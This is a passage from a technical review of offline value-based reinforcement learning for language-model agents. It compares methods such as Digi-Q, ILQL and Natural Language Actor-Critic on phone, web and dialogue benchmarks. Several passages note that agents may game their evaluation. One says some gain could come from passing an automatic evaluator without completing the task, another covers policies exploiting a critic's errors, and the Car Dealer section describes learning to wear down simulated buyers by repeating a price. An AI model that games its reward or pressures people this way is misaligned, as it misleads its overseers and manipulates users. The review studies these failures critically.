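A guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school mathematics problems from 69.1 to 78.4 percent. It also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harder competition problems from 60.6 to 63.1 percent. Most of the gain does not depend on the special formula. A guide that used average rewards reached 77.8 percent on the grade-school problems, though the KL divergence from the reference model was more than twice as large. A second round of data collection added about one percentage point on grade-school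 validation problems.

That small gain suggests that a fixed set of attempts by the reference model might be nearly enough, which would bring the method close to offline learning. Applying the method to logged conversations would be harder. If the 5 percent chance depends on a buyer's mood instead of the model's next words, no guide can make the good outcome more likely. Such an offer is worth 0.05, but the formula still gives it 0.70.

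## Critics on frozen features and critics that answer in words

A large model also keeps its pre-trained knowledge if TD updates never reach most of its weights. Yang and colleagues list freezing the large model and training a separate value network as one way to apply value-based methods to language models. The value network can be small because the frozen model has already converted the text or screenshot into features, a list of numbers. Two later designs still use the large model to make decisions, but give it the critic's assessment in words.

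A policy can still exploit a small critic's errors. ArCHer's policy gradient collapsed offline because nothing constrained it, so each of these designs needs a way to keep the agent from choosing actions that the critic overrates.

### Features that leave out the action

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to operate an Android phone. The agent sees a screenshot and writes a command such as "click (0.8, 0.2)", where the numbers give a position on the screen. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judges whether the task is complete, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is.

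The critic builds on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. Bai and colleagues found that LLaVA could answer questions about a screen but often failed to predict whether a click would open a new page. If LLaVA's features hardly change with the position of the click, a small network on top of them can't separate good clicks from bad ones. Q(s, a) is then close to V(s), so all advantages are close to zero. The backups may also amplify random differences between the features of unseen actions.

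Digi-Q therefore begins by fine-tuning the model without rewards. It labels each logged step "yes" if the screenshots before and after the action differ by more than a set threshold, and "no" otherwise. The model learns to predict this label from the first screenshot and the action. This pushes the features to record what an action will do, but not which action is better, since a click on the wrong product changes the screen as much as a click on the right one.

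After this stage, Bai and colleagues freeze the model and use its internal representation of the yes-or-no answer as input to the critic. TD learning updates only a small network, about 1 percent of the parameters. They use ArCHer's losses, so V learns the average Q-value of the actions that the current policy would sample. Because the critic finishes training before the policy starts to change, V estimates the value of the starting policy. Digi-Q is therefore a one-step method, even though it uses TD learning.

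Bai and colleagues also tried training all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model with TD learning. This was hard to tune, and after a certain point, more training made the critic agree less with human judgments of which actions were good.

### Imitating the best of sixteen commands

Digi-Q turns these values into a policy by best-of-N extraction. For each logged screen, it samples N = 16 commands from a model trained to imitate the log and ranks them by Q-value. It then fine-tunes the policy on the top command if its advantage is positive. Once trained, the policy chooses commands without using the critic.

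Suppose, as in the ArCHer example, that the imitation model generates the winning question at the midpoint of the guessing game 10 percent of the time. Sixteen samples will include that question 81 percent of the time. When they don't, the best candidate has a negative advantage and the method learns nothing from that context. A method that uses only the logged question would find a good example in 10 percent of cases.

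The policy can only learn commands that the imitation model produced, which rules out most of the strange actions that a critic might overrate. Even among 16 equally good candidates, the critic overrates the one it ranks highest by about 1.8 standard deviations of its error on average, though the error would be much larger with a maximum over the whole vocabulary. If the critic consistently overrates a plausible command, however, the policy will learn it.

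The logs contain roughly 1,000 to 1,300 attempts for each of two sets of tasks from Android-in-the-Wild. An earlier agent, AutoUI, produced them. These are the success rates on test tasks, in percent:

| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered behavior cloning | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2 | 58.0 |
| DigiRL with online training | 74.5 | 57.3 |

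DigiRL, the best earlier offline method, uses Monte Carlo returns and a value function that depends only on the state. Digi-Q improves on it by a relative 21.2 percent on average and roughly matches the version of DigiRL that trains by interacting with the phone.

Each score is based on only 96 instructions. An automatic evaluator also decides success, so some of the gain could come from passing the evaluator without completing the task. The absolute scores are dated as well. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100 percent on AndroidWorld, a different set of phone tasks, using several agents that divide the work.

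### What the Android ablations explain

Bai and colleagues changed one part of Digi-Q at a time on the shopping tasks, where the policy that produced the logged data succeeds 25.0 percent of the time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full Digi-Q | 58.0 |
| Features from LLaVA without the yes-or-no stage | 31.9 |
| Features from two older encoders, BLIP-2 and BERT | 47.6 |
| Critic trained on Monte Carlo returns | 37.5 |
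| Policy gradient instead of best-of-N | 37.5 |
| Advantage-weighted regression instead of best-of-N | 19.4 |

The tuned features clearly help, but the reason is less certain. Bai and colleagues attribute the poor result with untuned LLaVA to a critic that ignores the action. But when they inspected the learned values, they found this flaw mainly in the critic built on BLIP-2 and BERT, which produced a better agent than the untuned LLaVA critic. The untuned LLaVA critic distinguished between actions, but not between clicks at different positions.

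TD learning outperforms Monte Carlo returns by 20.5 points. In principle, both critics estimate the values of the same starting policy, so the gain must come from more accurate estimates. Phone control suits TD learning better than dialogue does. The critic's input consists of the task, the last two screenshots and the previous action, so many attempts pass through nearly the same state, such as a shop's search page. States rarely repeat in this way when the input is a full conversation.

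The score of 19.4 for advantage-weighted regression is hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues consider the method too conservative, but a policy that only copied the log would score about 25. DigiRL uses the same kind of regression and reaches 47.6. The implementation or tuning may therefore explain part of the gap between 19.4 and 58.0.

Performance also rose with each increase in the number of candidates, from 1 to 4, 8 and 16. This fits the calculation for the guessing game, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good command.

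### Ranking candidates while the agent acts

In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) use the critic to choose actions at run time and never train the agent. At each step on a website, a frozen vision-language model proposes three actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. The Q-network has about 11 million parameters and learns by implicit Q-learning.

The method takes its features from an untuned 3-billion-parameter model, and features of this kind worked poorly in Digi-Q. But the frozen model encodes the state, the task and the action separately, so the Q-network receives the action as a separate input. This may be why the method works without a yes-or-no stage.

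The test was WebVoyager, a set of 590 tasks on live websites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Single proposal | Random choice of three | GPT-4.1 chooses | Q-network chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 40.3 | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1 | 58.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4 | 72.1 | – | 88.8 |

Choosing with the Q-network works far better than choosing at random from the same lists. For the small agent, however, a prompted GPT-4.1 with no training on the task does almost as well. The larger Qwen model reaches 73.5 percent when it judges its own candidates, which accounts for more than half of its gain. The Q-network's clearest advantage over a prompted judge is its lower cost.

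Biré and colleagues collected attempts with random exploration, trained a critic, used it to collect better attempts, and repeated the cycle, so the training data did not come from a fixed log. They found that a high expectile τ made the critic overconfident when the data contained many failures, so they lowered τ from 0.8 to 0.7 for the two Qwen agents.

Giving the critic more candidates to choose from did not help. With a critic trained on lists of three, the small agent scored 55.7 percent with three candidates, 53.9 with five and 54.5 with eight. Longer lists tended to include filler such as refreshing the page, and Biré and colleagues suspect the critic was trained on too few such actions to judge them. The critic also works poorly on proposals from an agent whose attempts it wasn't trained on. A critic trained on GPT-4.1's attempts raised the 7-billion-parameter agent only to 43.1 percent.

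They conclude that the main bottleneck is the list of proposals. On a flight-booking task that the small agent always failed, the correct action was missing from the list in about half of the steps. Their figures also suggest the critic is weak, at least on that task. When the correct action was on the list, the Q-network chose it only 27 percent of the time, less than the 33 percent expected from guessing among three proposals.

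In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a general decision model called Jev, instead of a critic trained for the task, to estimate the probability that each candidate action is correct. The agent keeps its first choice unless that choice scores below a threshold and another candidate scores higher by a set margin. This limits the damage from small scoring errors. For a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter agent, average accuracy per step on six sets of recorded tasks rose from 46.7 to 58.8 percent. GUI-Critic-R1, a model trained to check such actions, reached 53.0 percent.

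Fan and colleagues also found that Jev made significantly worse choices when it received a tap's coordinates as text alongside the screenshot than when the tap was drawn on the screenshot as a circle. This supports the premise of Digi-Q's first stage, that a model may process both the screen and the coordinates without connecting them. The study does not compare Jev with a critic trained by TD learning, and most of its tests score single steps, so it does not show how much a long-term value would add.

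### Keeping only the logged tokens that look good

A stricter safeguard is to imitate only logged actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) does this with whole commands. It attaches two small value heads to the model's last hidden state and trains the policy toward the logged actions that the critic scores highly.

Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM Q-Learning*, apply the same idea to single tokens. They add a second output head to a vision-language model, which predicts a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning then uses a logged token a after history h only if

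Q(h, a) > Σ π(b|h) Q(h, b) + β

The sum is the average Q-value under the current policy, so when the threshold β is 0, the filter keeps tokens with a positive advantage. At the midpoint of the guessing game, it would keep "Does" and drop "Is". Advantage-weighted regression would still imitate "Is", but with less weight.

Filtering by token lets the agent learn from bad decisions. A logged command may click the wrong button but have the correct format, and the model can copy the format without copying the choice of button. This matters for small open models, which often fail because the software cannot parse their commands.

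Grigsby and colleagues train the model with LoRA, so it is not fully frozen. The TD loss updates the LoRA matrices, which the language head also depends on. The advantage is that training needs only one large model, unlike in the original ILQL.

When nearly all tokens are equally good, small errors in the critic determine which ones the filter keeps, and training resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a random part of the data. This wastes data but does little harm, since every token kept still comes from the log.

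Grigsby and colleagues also tried training the policy to maximize Q directly. This failed on simple card games because the critic's values for tokens absent from the data were essentially random. With the filter, two small models learned from mostly random play and matched or exceeded a reference score from an online method before they began any online practice.

A harder offline test used 340,000 actions, many of them inaccurate or irrelevant, from 27 web-navigation tasks. The filter brought the weakest vision-language model, with 1.9 billion parameters, closer to the performance of a larger language model that had helped produce the data. The baseline was plain fine-tuning on all the data, though filtered behavior cloning would have been a more demanding comparison.

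### Forecasts that a frontier model can read

Many of the strongest models are available only through an API that returns text, so outsiders cannot train their weights with TD learning. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) train a small value network offline and add its estimates to the prompt of one such model, GPT-4.

The value network scores the agent's thoughts, which are short statements of strategy, instead of its exact words. It estimates Q(s, a, g), where s is the situation, a is the thought and g is a goal, such as "the donor wants to learn more". A language model summarizes the history, and GPT-3 turns the texts into embeddings. The network has only two hidden layers. Training uses implicit Q-learning, with the goal as an extra input and a reward for reaching it.

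At each turn, GPT-4 proposes a thought and imagines two good and two bad outcomes. The network assigns a number to each outcome, and GPT-4 may then revise the thought. In one example, the agent plans to tell a skeptical donor about a charity's achievements. The network assigns 0.58 to the outcome where the donor remains unconvinced and 0.11 to the one where the donor becomes interested. GPT-4 changes its plan and addresses the donor's doubts with financial reports.

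Hong and colleagues describe these numbers as likelihoods, but the training procedure gives two reasons for caution. First, the goal in each training example is a state that the same logged conversation later reached, so the examples contain no missed goals. A table fitted to them would store the discount factor raised to the number of remaining steps, which measures how soon a goal is reached, not how likely it is to be reached. Second, the expectile favors later thoughts that lead toward the goal, so the estimate for a bad outcome is calculated as if the agent will steer toward it. This exaggerates the risk for an agent trying to avoid that outcome. The numbers may still help GPT-4 if they rank the outcomes sensibly.

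The experiments used fixed logs from weaker agents. The tasks were WebShop, the deception game Avalon, and persuading a simulated donor to contribute up to $2.

| Agent | WebShop score | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 55.1 | 21% | $0.54 |
| GPT-4 with tree search, 30 simulations | 74.9 | 38% | $0.78 |
| Planning without Search | 78.2 | 47% | $0.87 |
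| A single success estimate instead of goals | 55.4 | 25% | $0.53 |
| GPT-4 picks from five thoughts, no revision | 55.6 | 28% | $0.61 |

The method clearly beat plain prompting. It also took about 5 seconds per decision on WebShop, compared with 46 seconds for the strongest search method. Offline ArCHer scored 57.3 on WebShop, but it controlled the much weaker GPT-2, so the difference in scores could come from the model, the method, or both.

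No step maximizes the critic's output, so one inflated estimate cannot determine the action automatically, and GPT-4 can disregard a number that makes no sense. However, the network only assesses outcomes that GPT-4 proposes. The ablations suggest that specific forecasts help GPT-4 more than a single number does, but in the version with five thoughts, GPT-4 made the selection. The study never tests the obvious alternative of choosing the thought that the value network rates most likely to succeed, as Best-of-Q does with actions.

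### A Bellman backup in words

*Planning without Search* still computes its values as numbers. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) trains a critic that outputs text. The critic describes what is likely to happen after an action, states whether the action was optimal, and suggests an improvement. The same language model serves as agent and critic, with different prompts.

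The critic learns through a language Bellman backup. Suppose that halfway through the guessing game, the player asks whether the object is alive, and the answer is yes. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the answer and predicts that the player will have to guess between a sparrow and a trout. A further prompt merges the observed answer and the prediction into one description, with more emphasis on the immediate event. The critic is trained to write this description from the earlier context and the question alone, before seeing the answer.

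Like other TD methods, this one can learn from old data, but its predictions must vary as real outcomes do. Hong and colleagues sample only one imagined future for each critique. If a risky offer succeeds one time in ten, an accurate critic would still sometimes praise it because the sampled future happened to be a success.

A refinement policy, the same model with a different prompt, reads the critique and rewrites the action. Here the new action might be to ask whether the object lives in water. Fine-tuning then teaches the agent to produce the rewritten action directly. The agent can thus discover an action that it would almost never have sampled.

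Hong and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy, assuming that refinement always improves an action and that merging two descriptions works like adding discounted rewards. They acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to ensure in practice.

They tested the method on Twenty Questions and on τ-bench, in which an agent talks to simulated customers and changes their orders or bookings. These are the percentages of successful episodes with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

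| Training method | Twenty Questions | Retail customers | Airline customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| Text critic ranks sampled actions | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, new data only | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, half replayed data | 30.8 | 58 | 41 |

Hong and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement over standard reinforcement learning on Twenty Questions and retail service. On retail service, only the 7-billion-parameter model improved that much, with its score rising from 32 to 42 percent. The larger model improved by about 8 percent in relative terms. Adding refinement to ranking barely helps on Twenty Questions but helps more on customer service, where a critique can identify the rule that an action would break.

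The method is off-policy, but none of these experiments is fully offline. Even the replay version takes half of each batch from new attempts by the current agent. Replay halves the number of new attempts needed without a consistent loss in performance, which is encouraging for offline use, but fully offline training still needs to be tested.

Nothing restricts the rewritten actions to those in the data, so without new attempts the only check on them is the model's own evaluation. The agent, critic and refinement policy also share their weights, so they may all make the same mistake about a customer or a tool. With a fixed log, the agent could keep training on a bad rewrite because no new attempt would show that it fails.

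The text critic predicted outcomes less accurately than a numerical critic trained on Monte Carlo returns. Hong and colleagues had another model convert the critiques into probabilities of success, which explained 33 percent of the variation in retail outcomes, compared with 41 percent for the numerical critic and 18 percent for an untrained text critic. The text critic therefore probably helps by giving the agent advice it can act on. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a different advantage in a related comparison, where critics that generate text overtook those with a numerical head in the long run during reinforcement learning.

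Relying on prompts also makes long training runs unstable. As fine-tuning continued, the model got worse at following the instructions for critique and refinement, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this happened. Penalizing departures from the original model prevented the collapse but did not significantly improve the final score.

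## Independent comparisons and why the gains proved fragile

Most of the favorable results for offline Q-learning on text come from the people who designed the method being tested. Two studies from 2023 compared ILQL with simpler methods on the same logs. Sodhi and colleagues, who ran one of them, had no part in developing ILQL. Abdulhai and colleagues, who ran the other, included two of ILQL's inventors, Charlie Snell and Sergey Levine. Their benchmark is therefore not fully independent, but this makes its results against ILQL more convincing.

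### Suggesting replies to customer-service agents

Sodhi and colleagues used three dialogue datasets. ABCD contains more than 10,000 retail customer-service chats covering 55 kinds of request. MultiWoz 2.2 has over 10,000 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about movie tickets. A suggested reply gets a reward of 1 if its BERTScore similarity to the human agent's reply is at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. This reward is a proxy for whether a human agent would click on the suggestion.

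They first fine-tuned a base model on the human conversations. The base model then wrote five replies to each context. These replies and the human one formed the log for the offline methods. Most experiments used DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of replies that earned the reward after training on 80 percent of the log.

| Dataset | Base model | Cloning the whole log | Filtered behavior cloning | Decision transformer |
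|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 27.6 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| MultiWoz 2.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| TaskMaster-3 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

The two reward-aware methods improved on the base model by up to about five percentage points, and human annotators also scored them higher. Five annotators rated replies to 100 ABCD contexts from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply. The decision transformer averaged 2.36, filtered cloning 2.27 and the base model 1.98. With only 20 percent of the log, the decision transformer beat filtered cloning on all three datasets, and Sodhi and colleagues recommend it as the practical choice.

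PPO, which generated new replies throughout training, earned the reward 27.4, 14.7 and 45.2 percent of the time. Sodhi and colleagues describe it as better than the base model, but its reward on ABCD was slightly lower than the base model's. It was also slower than filtered cloning, taking 1.95 hours per pass over the data compared with 0.48.

ILQL does not appear in the table because Sodhi and colleagues used it only to rank replies written by the base model. They found it more effective in that role than as a generator. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, had credited logit perturbation with improving both performance and stability. When each method ranked the same candidates, the top choices earned the reward this often:

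| Ranking method | ABCD | TaskMaster-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.1 | 38.8 |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 26.6 | 42.6 |
| Decision transformer | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| ILQL | 28.5 | 43.9 |

ILQL was the best ranker on ABCD and nearly tied for first on TaskMaster-3. Its lead on ABCD may partly reflect the choice of similarity measure, because its picks scored lowest on METEOR, a different similarity measure. Ranking also missed much of the possible gain. On ABCD, ILQL's picks earned the reward 28.5 percent of the time, about one point more than a single reply from the base model, while a decision transformer that wrote its own replies earned it 32.1 percent of the time.

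The comparison may understate what ILQL can do. The listed settings give ILQL a window of 128 tokens, compared with 512 for the filtered model and the decision transformer, so it may have seen less of each conversation. The study also does not test the main promise of Q-learning, crediting an early turn for a later success, because every episode ends after a single reply.

### Ten scores from eight simulated tasks

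The benchmark by Abdulhai and colleagues does test credit assignment over several turns. Its Monte Carlo method is a one-step method that trains a Q head on observed returns. Like ILQL, it uses the Q-values to steer a behavior-cloned model. PPO could collect up to 100,000 new samples. GPT-4 was not trained on the tasks and played from examples in its prompt.

To compare tasks, Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the average reward so that 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average in the log and 100 is the highest. The two halves of this scale can cover very different ranges of reward, such as 18 points in the lower half and 76 in the upper half for the fully observed maze. The maze and a house-navigation game each come in two versions, and only the fully observed version tells the agent where it is.

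| Task | ILQL | Monte Carlo values | Filtered cloning | Cloning | PPO | Online filtered cloning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location given | 99.9 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 58.2 | 79.7 | 57.4 | 78.2 |
| Maze, location hidden | 76.3 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 42.4 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| House, location given | 91.8 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 87.1 | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| House, location hidden | 83.7 | 71.6 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 40.2 |
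| Wordle | 97.7 | 94.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 95.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.3 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 45.8 | 50.2 | 17.7 | 35.1 | 77.5 | 36.2 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 82.9 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 55.2 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 75.0 | 88.0 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 49.9 | 31.6 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 46.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 53.5 |

ILQL's best results are in the mazes. When the location is given, it loses about 7 points per walk, close to the minimum, while the Monte Carlo method loses 48. In Wordle it leads by only 0.12 guesses per game. The Monte Carlo method does better in all three dialogue tasks, by 0.3 questions per game in Twenty Questions and 1.3 in Guess My City. In Car Dealer, where the agent negotiates with a simulated buyer, ILQL also does worse than filtered cloning and barely improves on plain cloning.

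Abdulhai and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning algorithms outperform cloning across all tasks. This is true only if we count the best algorithm for each task. ILQL beats both offline cloning methods in nine of the ten rows, though by only 0.1 points in chess. The Monte Carlo method beats both in eight rows, and PPO does in seven. Someone who had to choose one algorithm in advance could not be sure it would beat cloning.

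The published figures also contain inconsistencies. The normalized and raw tables list identical numbers for Car Dealer, and the table of scoring ranges lists only a minimum for that task. For Guess My City, applying the stated formula to the raw scores gives ILQL 81 instead of the published 75 and filtered cloning 68 instead of 48. The Monte Carlo method still scores higher than both, at about 87, but its lead over ILQL falls from 13 points to about 6.

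Plain cloning also scores higher in Wordle than imitation alone should, reaching 79.9 on a scale where the log averages 50. The logged player chose a random word about two-thirds of the time and otherwise a word that fit the clues. A model that generates its most likely guesses would leave out most of the random ones. Some of the improvement over the log may therefore come from favoring likely guesses, without a critic.

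### A rerun in which the winner changes

In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between Monte Carlo values and ILQL on three tasks. They tested the agents on kinds of objects, car brands and products that were missing from the training logs. The smaller logs had about a tenth as many examples as the larger ones. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

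| Task and model | Log | Monte Carlo values | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | Smaller | 0.23 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.05 |
| WebShop, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Smaller | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| WebShop, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Larger | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | Smaller | 26.73 ± 0.39 | 27.22 ± 0.19 |
| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | Larger | 32.27 ± 0.39 | 35.33 ± 0.78 |
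| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Smaller | 1.01 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.08 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Larger | 2.22 ± 0.18 | 2.60 ± 0.21 |

With more data, the Monte Carlo method overtakes ILQL on WebShop, while the reverse happens on Twenty Questions. ILQL also wins at Car Dealer, where it lost in 2023, although the logs, rewards and test conditions have changed since then. The standard errors are based on 64 test conversations per agent and do not include variation between training runs. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on details that one would not expect from theory or the 2023 benchmark.

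The choice of data mattered more than the choice between these methods. Verma, Tec and colleagues propose learning a weight for each logged conversation, using a small validation set from the test categories. On the larger Twenty Questions log, this raised the Monte Carlo method's score from 2.22 to 3.83 and ILQL's from 2.60 to 5.38. The weights may not account for all of the improvement, because the procedure also trains the agent directly on the validation set.

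### Good logs and complete examples

The gains may have been small because the logged text already scored well on the reward. This explanation fits the study by Sodhi and colleagues, which rewarded similarity to what a person wrote, so imitating people already came close to the goal. It also fits ILQL's failure to beat filtered cloning on image dialogues with the standard reward.

In the Twenty Questions dialogues of Abdulhai and colleagues, the logged guesser loses most games, and Monte Carlo values improve on plain cloning by 30 points. ILQL improves on it by less, and a lack of room for improvement does not explain the difference.

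Whether the log contains complete examples of success seems to matter more. In Twenty Questions, the guesser finds each of the 158 objects in at least one game, so an agent can learn to win without combining games. To build the maze log, Abdulhai and colleagues divided the maze into three parts and kept each walk inside one part. No walk leads from a distant start to the goal, and 85 percent of the moves are random. To learn the full route, an agent must pass values from one walk to another, which it can do with Bellman backups but not with Monte Carlo returns.

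This explains ILQL's lead in the mazes. But it also implies that ILQL and the Monte Carlo method should tie where an agent doesn't need to combine trajectories, so ILQL's losses in dialogue need a further explanation.

### Histories that do not recur

When histories do not recur, repeated backups help only if the network generalizes across different histories that lead to the same situation. If it generalizes poorly, backups replace an observed outcome with an unreliable prediction.

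The chess endgame results support this explanation. About 93 percent of the positions in the log are unique, and the Monte Carlo agent wins 69 percent of its test games, compared with 57 percent for ILQL. The text is simple and the model is GPT-2 small, so neither complex language nor a large network can explain ILQL's lower win rate.

The maze with hidden locations is counterevidence. The agent sees its past moves and the surrounding walls but not its coordinates, so two walks that reach the same spot usually have different histories. Every method scores lower than when the location is given, but ILQL's lead over the Monte Carlo method only falls from 25 points to 24. The network must have learned to connect different histories of the same location, although this is much easier in a small maze than in a sales conversation.

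*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* tries to fix this by replacing the agent's full history with a list of completed subtasks and a short written summary of progress, so that different routes to the same situation produce similar inputs. Removing the summaries lowered performance with each language model tested. This result does not show how much the critic benefited, because a shorter and clearer input also helps the part of the agent that chooses actions.

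Sodhi and colleagues predicted that ILQL and the decision transformer would perform comparably if dialogue has a tree structure. Their results match this prediction on TaskMaster-3 but not on ABCD, where ILQL does better. The two methods differ in more than their ability to combine trajectories, so neither result settles whether dialogue has a tree structure.

### Unstable learning in larger networks

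Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full TD learning is harder to scale to tasks with complex text. Yang and colleagues describe the deadly triad, a known problem in which value estimates can diverge when a method learns from another policy's data, uses a neural network and trains on its own predictions. ILQL does all three, while a Monte Carlo critic doesn't train on its own predictions.

The benchmark cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the language in each task. Its text games use the smallest GPT-2, Twenty Questions and Guess My City use GPT-2 medium, and Car Dealer uses GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. ILQL does poorly in the task with the largest model, but that task also has the least predictable conversations. Training ILQL and the Monte Carlo method on one dialogue task at several model sizes would help separate these effects.

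In the symbolic version of the maze, which uses positions in place of text, both ordinary and conservative Q-learning scored 100, so Q-learning can solve the underlying problem. ILQL scored nearly as high in the text version when it was given its location, so converting a task to text does not by itself make TD learning fail.

Results from larger models are mixed. The team behind the Android agent Digi-Q struggled to train all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model with TD learning. In the 2026 rerun, however, ILQL beat the Monte Carlo method on WebShop with an 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller log. That model was trained with QLoRA, which keeps a compressed version of the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The difficulty may therefore come more from letting TD updates change the whole network than from the network's size.

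### New heads on a pre-trained model

The randomly initialized value head may also have made the gains fragile. Q-SFT, which has no such head, beat ILQL by a wide margin when data was scarce and the models were larger.

The new Q head cannot be the whole explanation, because the Monte Carlo method also adds one and wins in all three dialogues of the 2023 benchmark. The head could still do more harm in TD learning, where its random early values enter the training targets and take time to disappear. Testing both methods with the same pre-trained value head would show how much this matters.

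### Settings that need a simulator

Offline learning is most useful when trial runs are impossible, but trial runs help to choose several of the benchmark agents' settings. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, ILQL's expectile τ is 0.99 for the mazes and 0.7 for the other tasks. The weight of its conservatism penalty ranges from 0.0001 to 1, and its steering strength β ranges from 1 to 32. They note that training and validation losses do not meaningfully measure how well a policy performs, so evaluation requires interaction.

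Steering strength may also affect the dialogue results, where β is 16 for the Monte Carlo method and 4 for ILQL. If both critics scored one token 0.5 points higher than another, the Monte Carlo agent would multiply the odds of choosing it over the other by about 3,000 and the ILQL agent by about 7. The comparison could still be fair, since the critics' Q-values may have different scales, but the ranking applies only to these two combinations of critic and steering strength.

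Simpler methods also need tuning. Sodhi and colleagues found that filtered cloning improved as they raised the reward threshold, then got worse when too few examples remained. They could measure this without new conversations because their reward only compares a generated reply with a logged one. In a negotiation, the log does not contain the buyer's answer to a new offer, so tuning any of these methods requires a simulator, real customers or a reliable way to estimate performance from old data.

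The need for tuning explains why results may not carry over from one project to another. But the Monte Carlo method also has a steering strength and a penalty weight to tune, so this need alone does not explain why ILQL loses to it.

### Simulated buyers who give in

Tactics that would fail with people may succeed against a language model playing the other party. Abdulhai and colleagues print a Car Dealer conversation in which the buyer says several times that $10,000 is the limit, but finally agrees to pay $15,000 after the seller keeps repeating that price. An agent trained on such conversations can learn that repeating a price persuades buyers to accept it.

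The simulators may also give an advantage to models related to the one that wrote their training data. Prompted GPT-4 beat every trained agent in Twenty Questions and Guess My City. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations used to train the simulators.

An agent can score well in simulation without producing strange text, though. Sixteen people rated conversations from GPT and from the Monte Carlo agent as about equally natural. The study did not include ILQL, and the agent's tactics might not work on a real buyer even if its language sounds natural.

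Automatic judges can miss factual errors. In one TaskMaster-3 example, the customer wants tickets for *The Gentlemen*, but both the filtered model and the decision transformer generate a request to confirm two tickets for *Family Jewels*. Most of the wording is right, but the film is wrong. Sodhi and colleagues also checked replies with a separate model that extracts the facts of a booking. On MultiWoz, this model recovered all the customer's requirements 47.4 percent of the time from conversations with filtered-cloning replies, compared with 45.8 percent for the base model and 56.5 percent for the human replies. Filtered cloning's higher similarity reward thus came with only a small gain in factual accuracy.

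These weaknesses make all of the scores weaker evidence about real users. They would explain the ranking of the methods only if some agents exploited the simulator more than others did.

### Small differences and single runs

The 2023 benchmark gives no error bars for its scores, and some of the gaps are small. Returns in the Twenty Questions log have a standard deviation of 2.56. If the trained agents' scores vary as much, each agent would have to play about 580 games before a difference of 0.3 questions reached two standard errors. The same calculation gives about 80 games per agent for the 1.3-question difference in Guess My City, where the standard deviation is 4.12.

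Another training run with a different random start could produce a better or worse critic from the same log, and playing more games would not measure that variation. The reversals in the 2026 rerun make this a serious concern for close results such as Twenty Questions, but less of one for the 25-point lead in the maze.

Both studies also used tiny models by current standards. Sodhi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to models with billions of parameters, and the largest model in the benchmark has 1.5 billion. A larger model might recognize equivalent situations better, which would help the critic, but it would also make the cloning baseline stronger.

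### Exploiting the critic or learning too little

A low score does not show whether the agent exploited the critic or the critic learned too little. In exploitation, the agent finds text that the critic values highly but that earns little reward, and stronger steering makes this problem worse. If the critic has learned too little, its values may hardly differ between tokens, in which case the agent behaves much like the cloned model.

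ArCHer's unconstrained offline policy, which scored the minimum of −20 in Twenty Questions, more likely collapsed because of exploitation than because of a failure to learn. ILQL's result in Car Dealer looks more like a failure to learn, since it scores only 1.8 points above plain cloning. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, ILQL improves on cloning by 26 and 45 points respectively, so its critic clearly learned something, though less than the Monte Carlo critic did. Either cause could explain ILQL's low success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks, which is often below that of plain fine-tuning.

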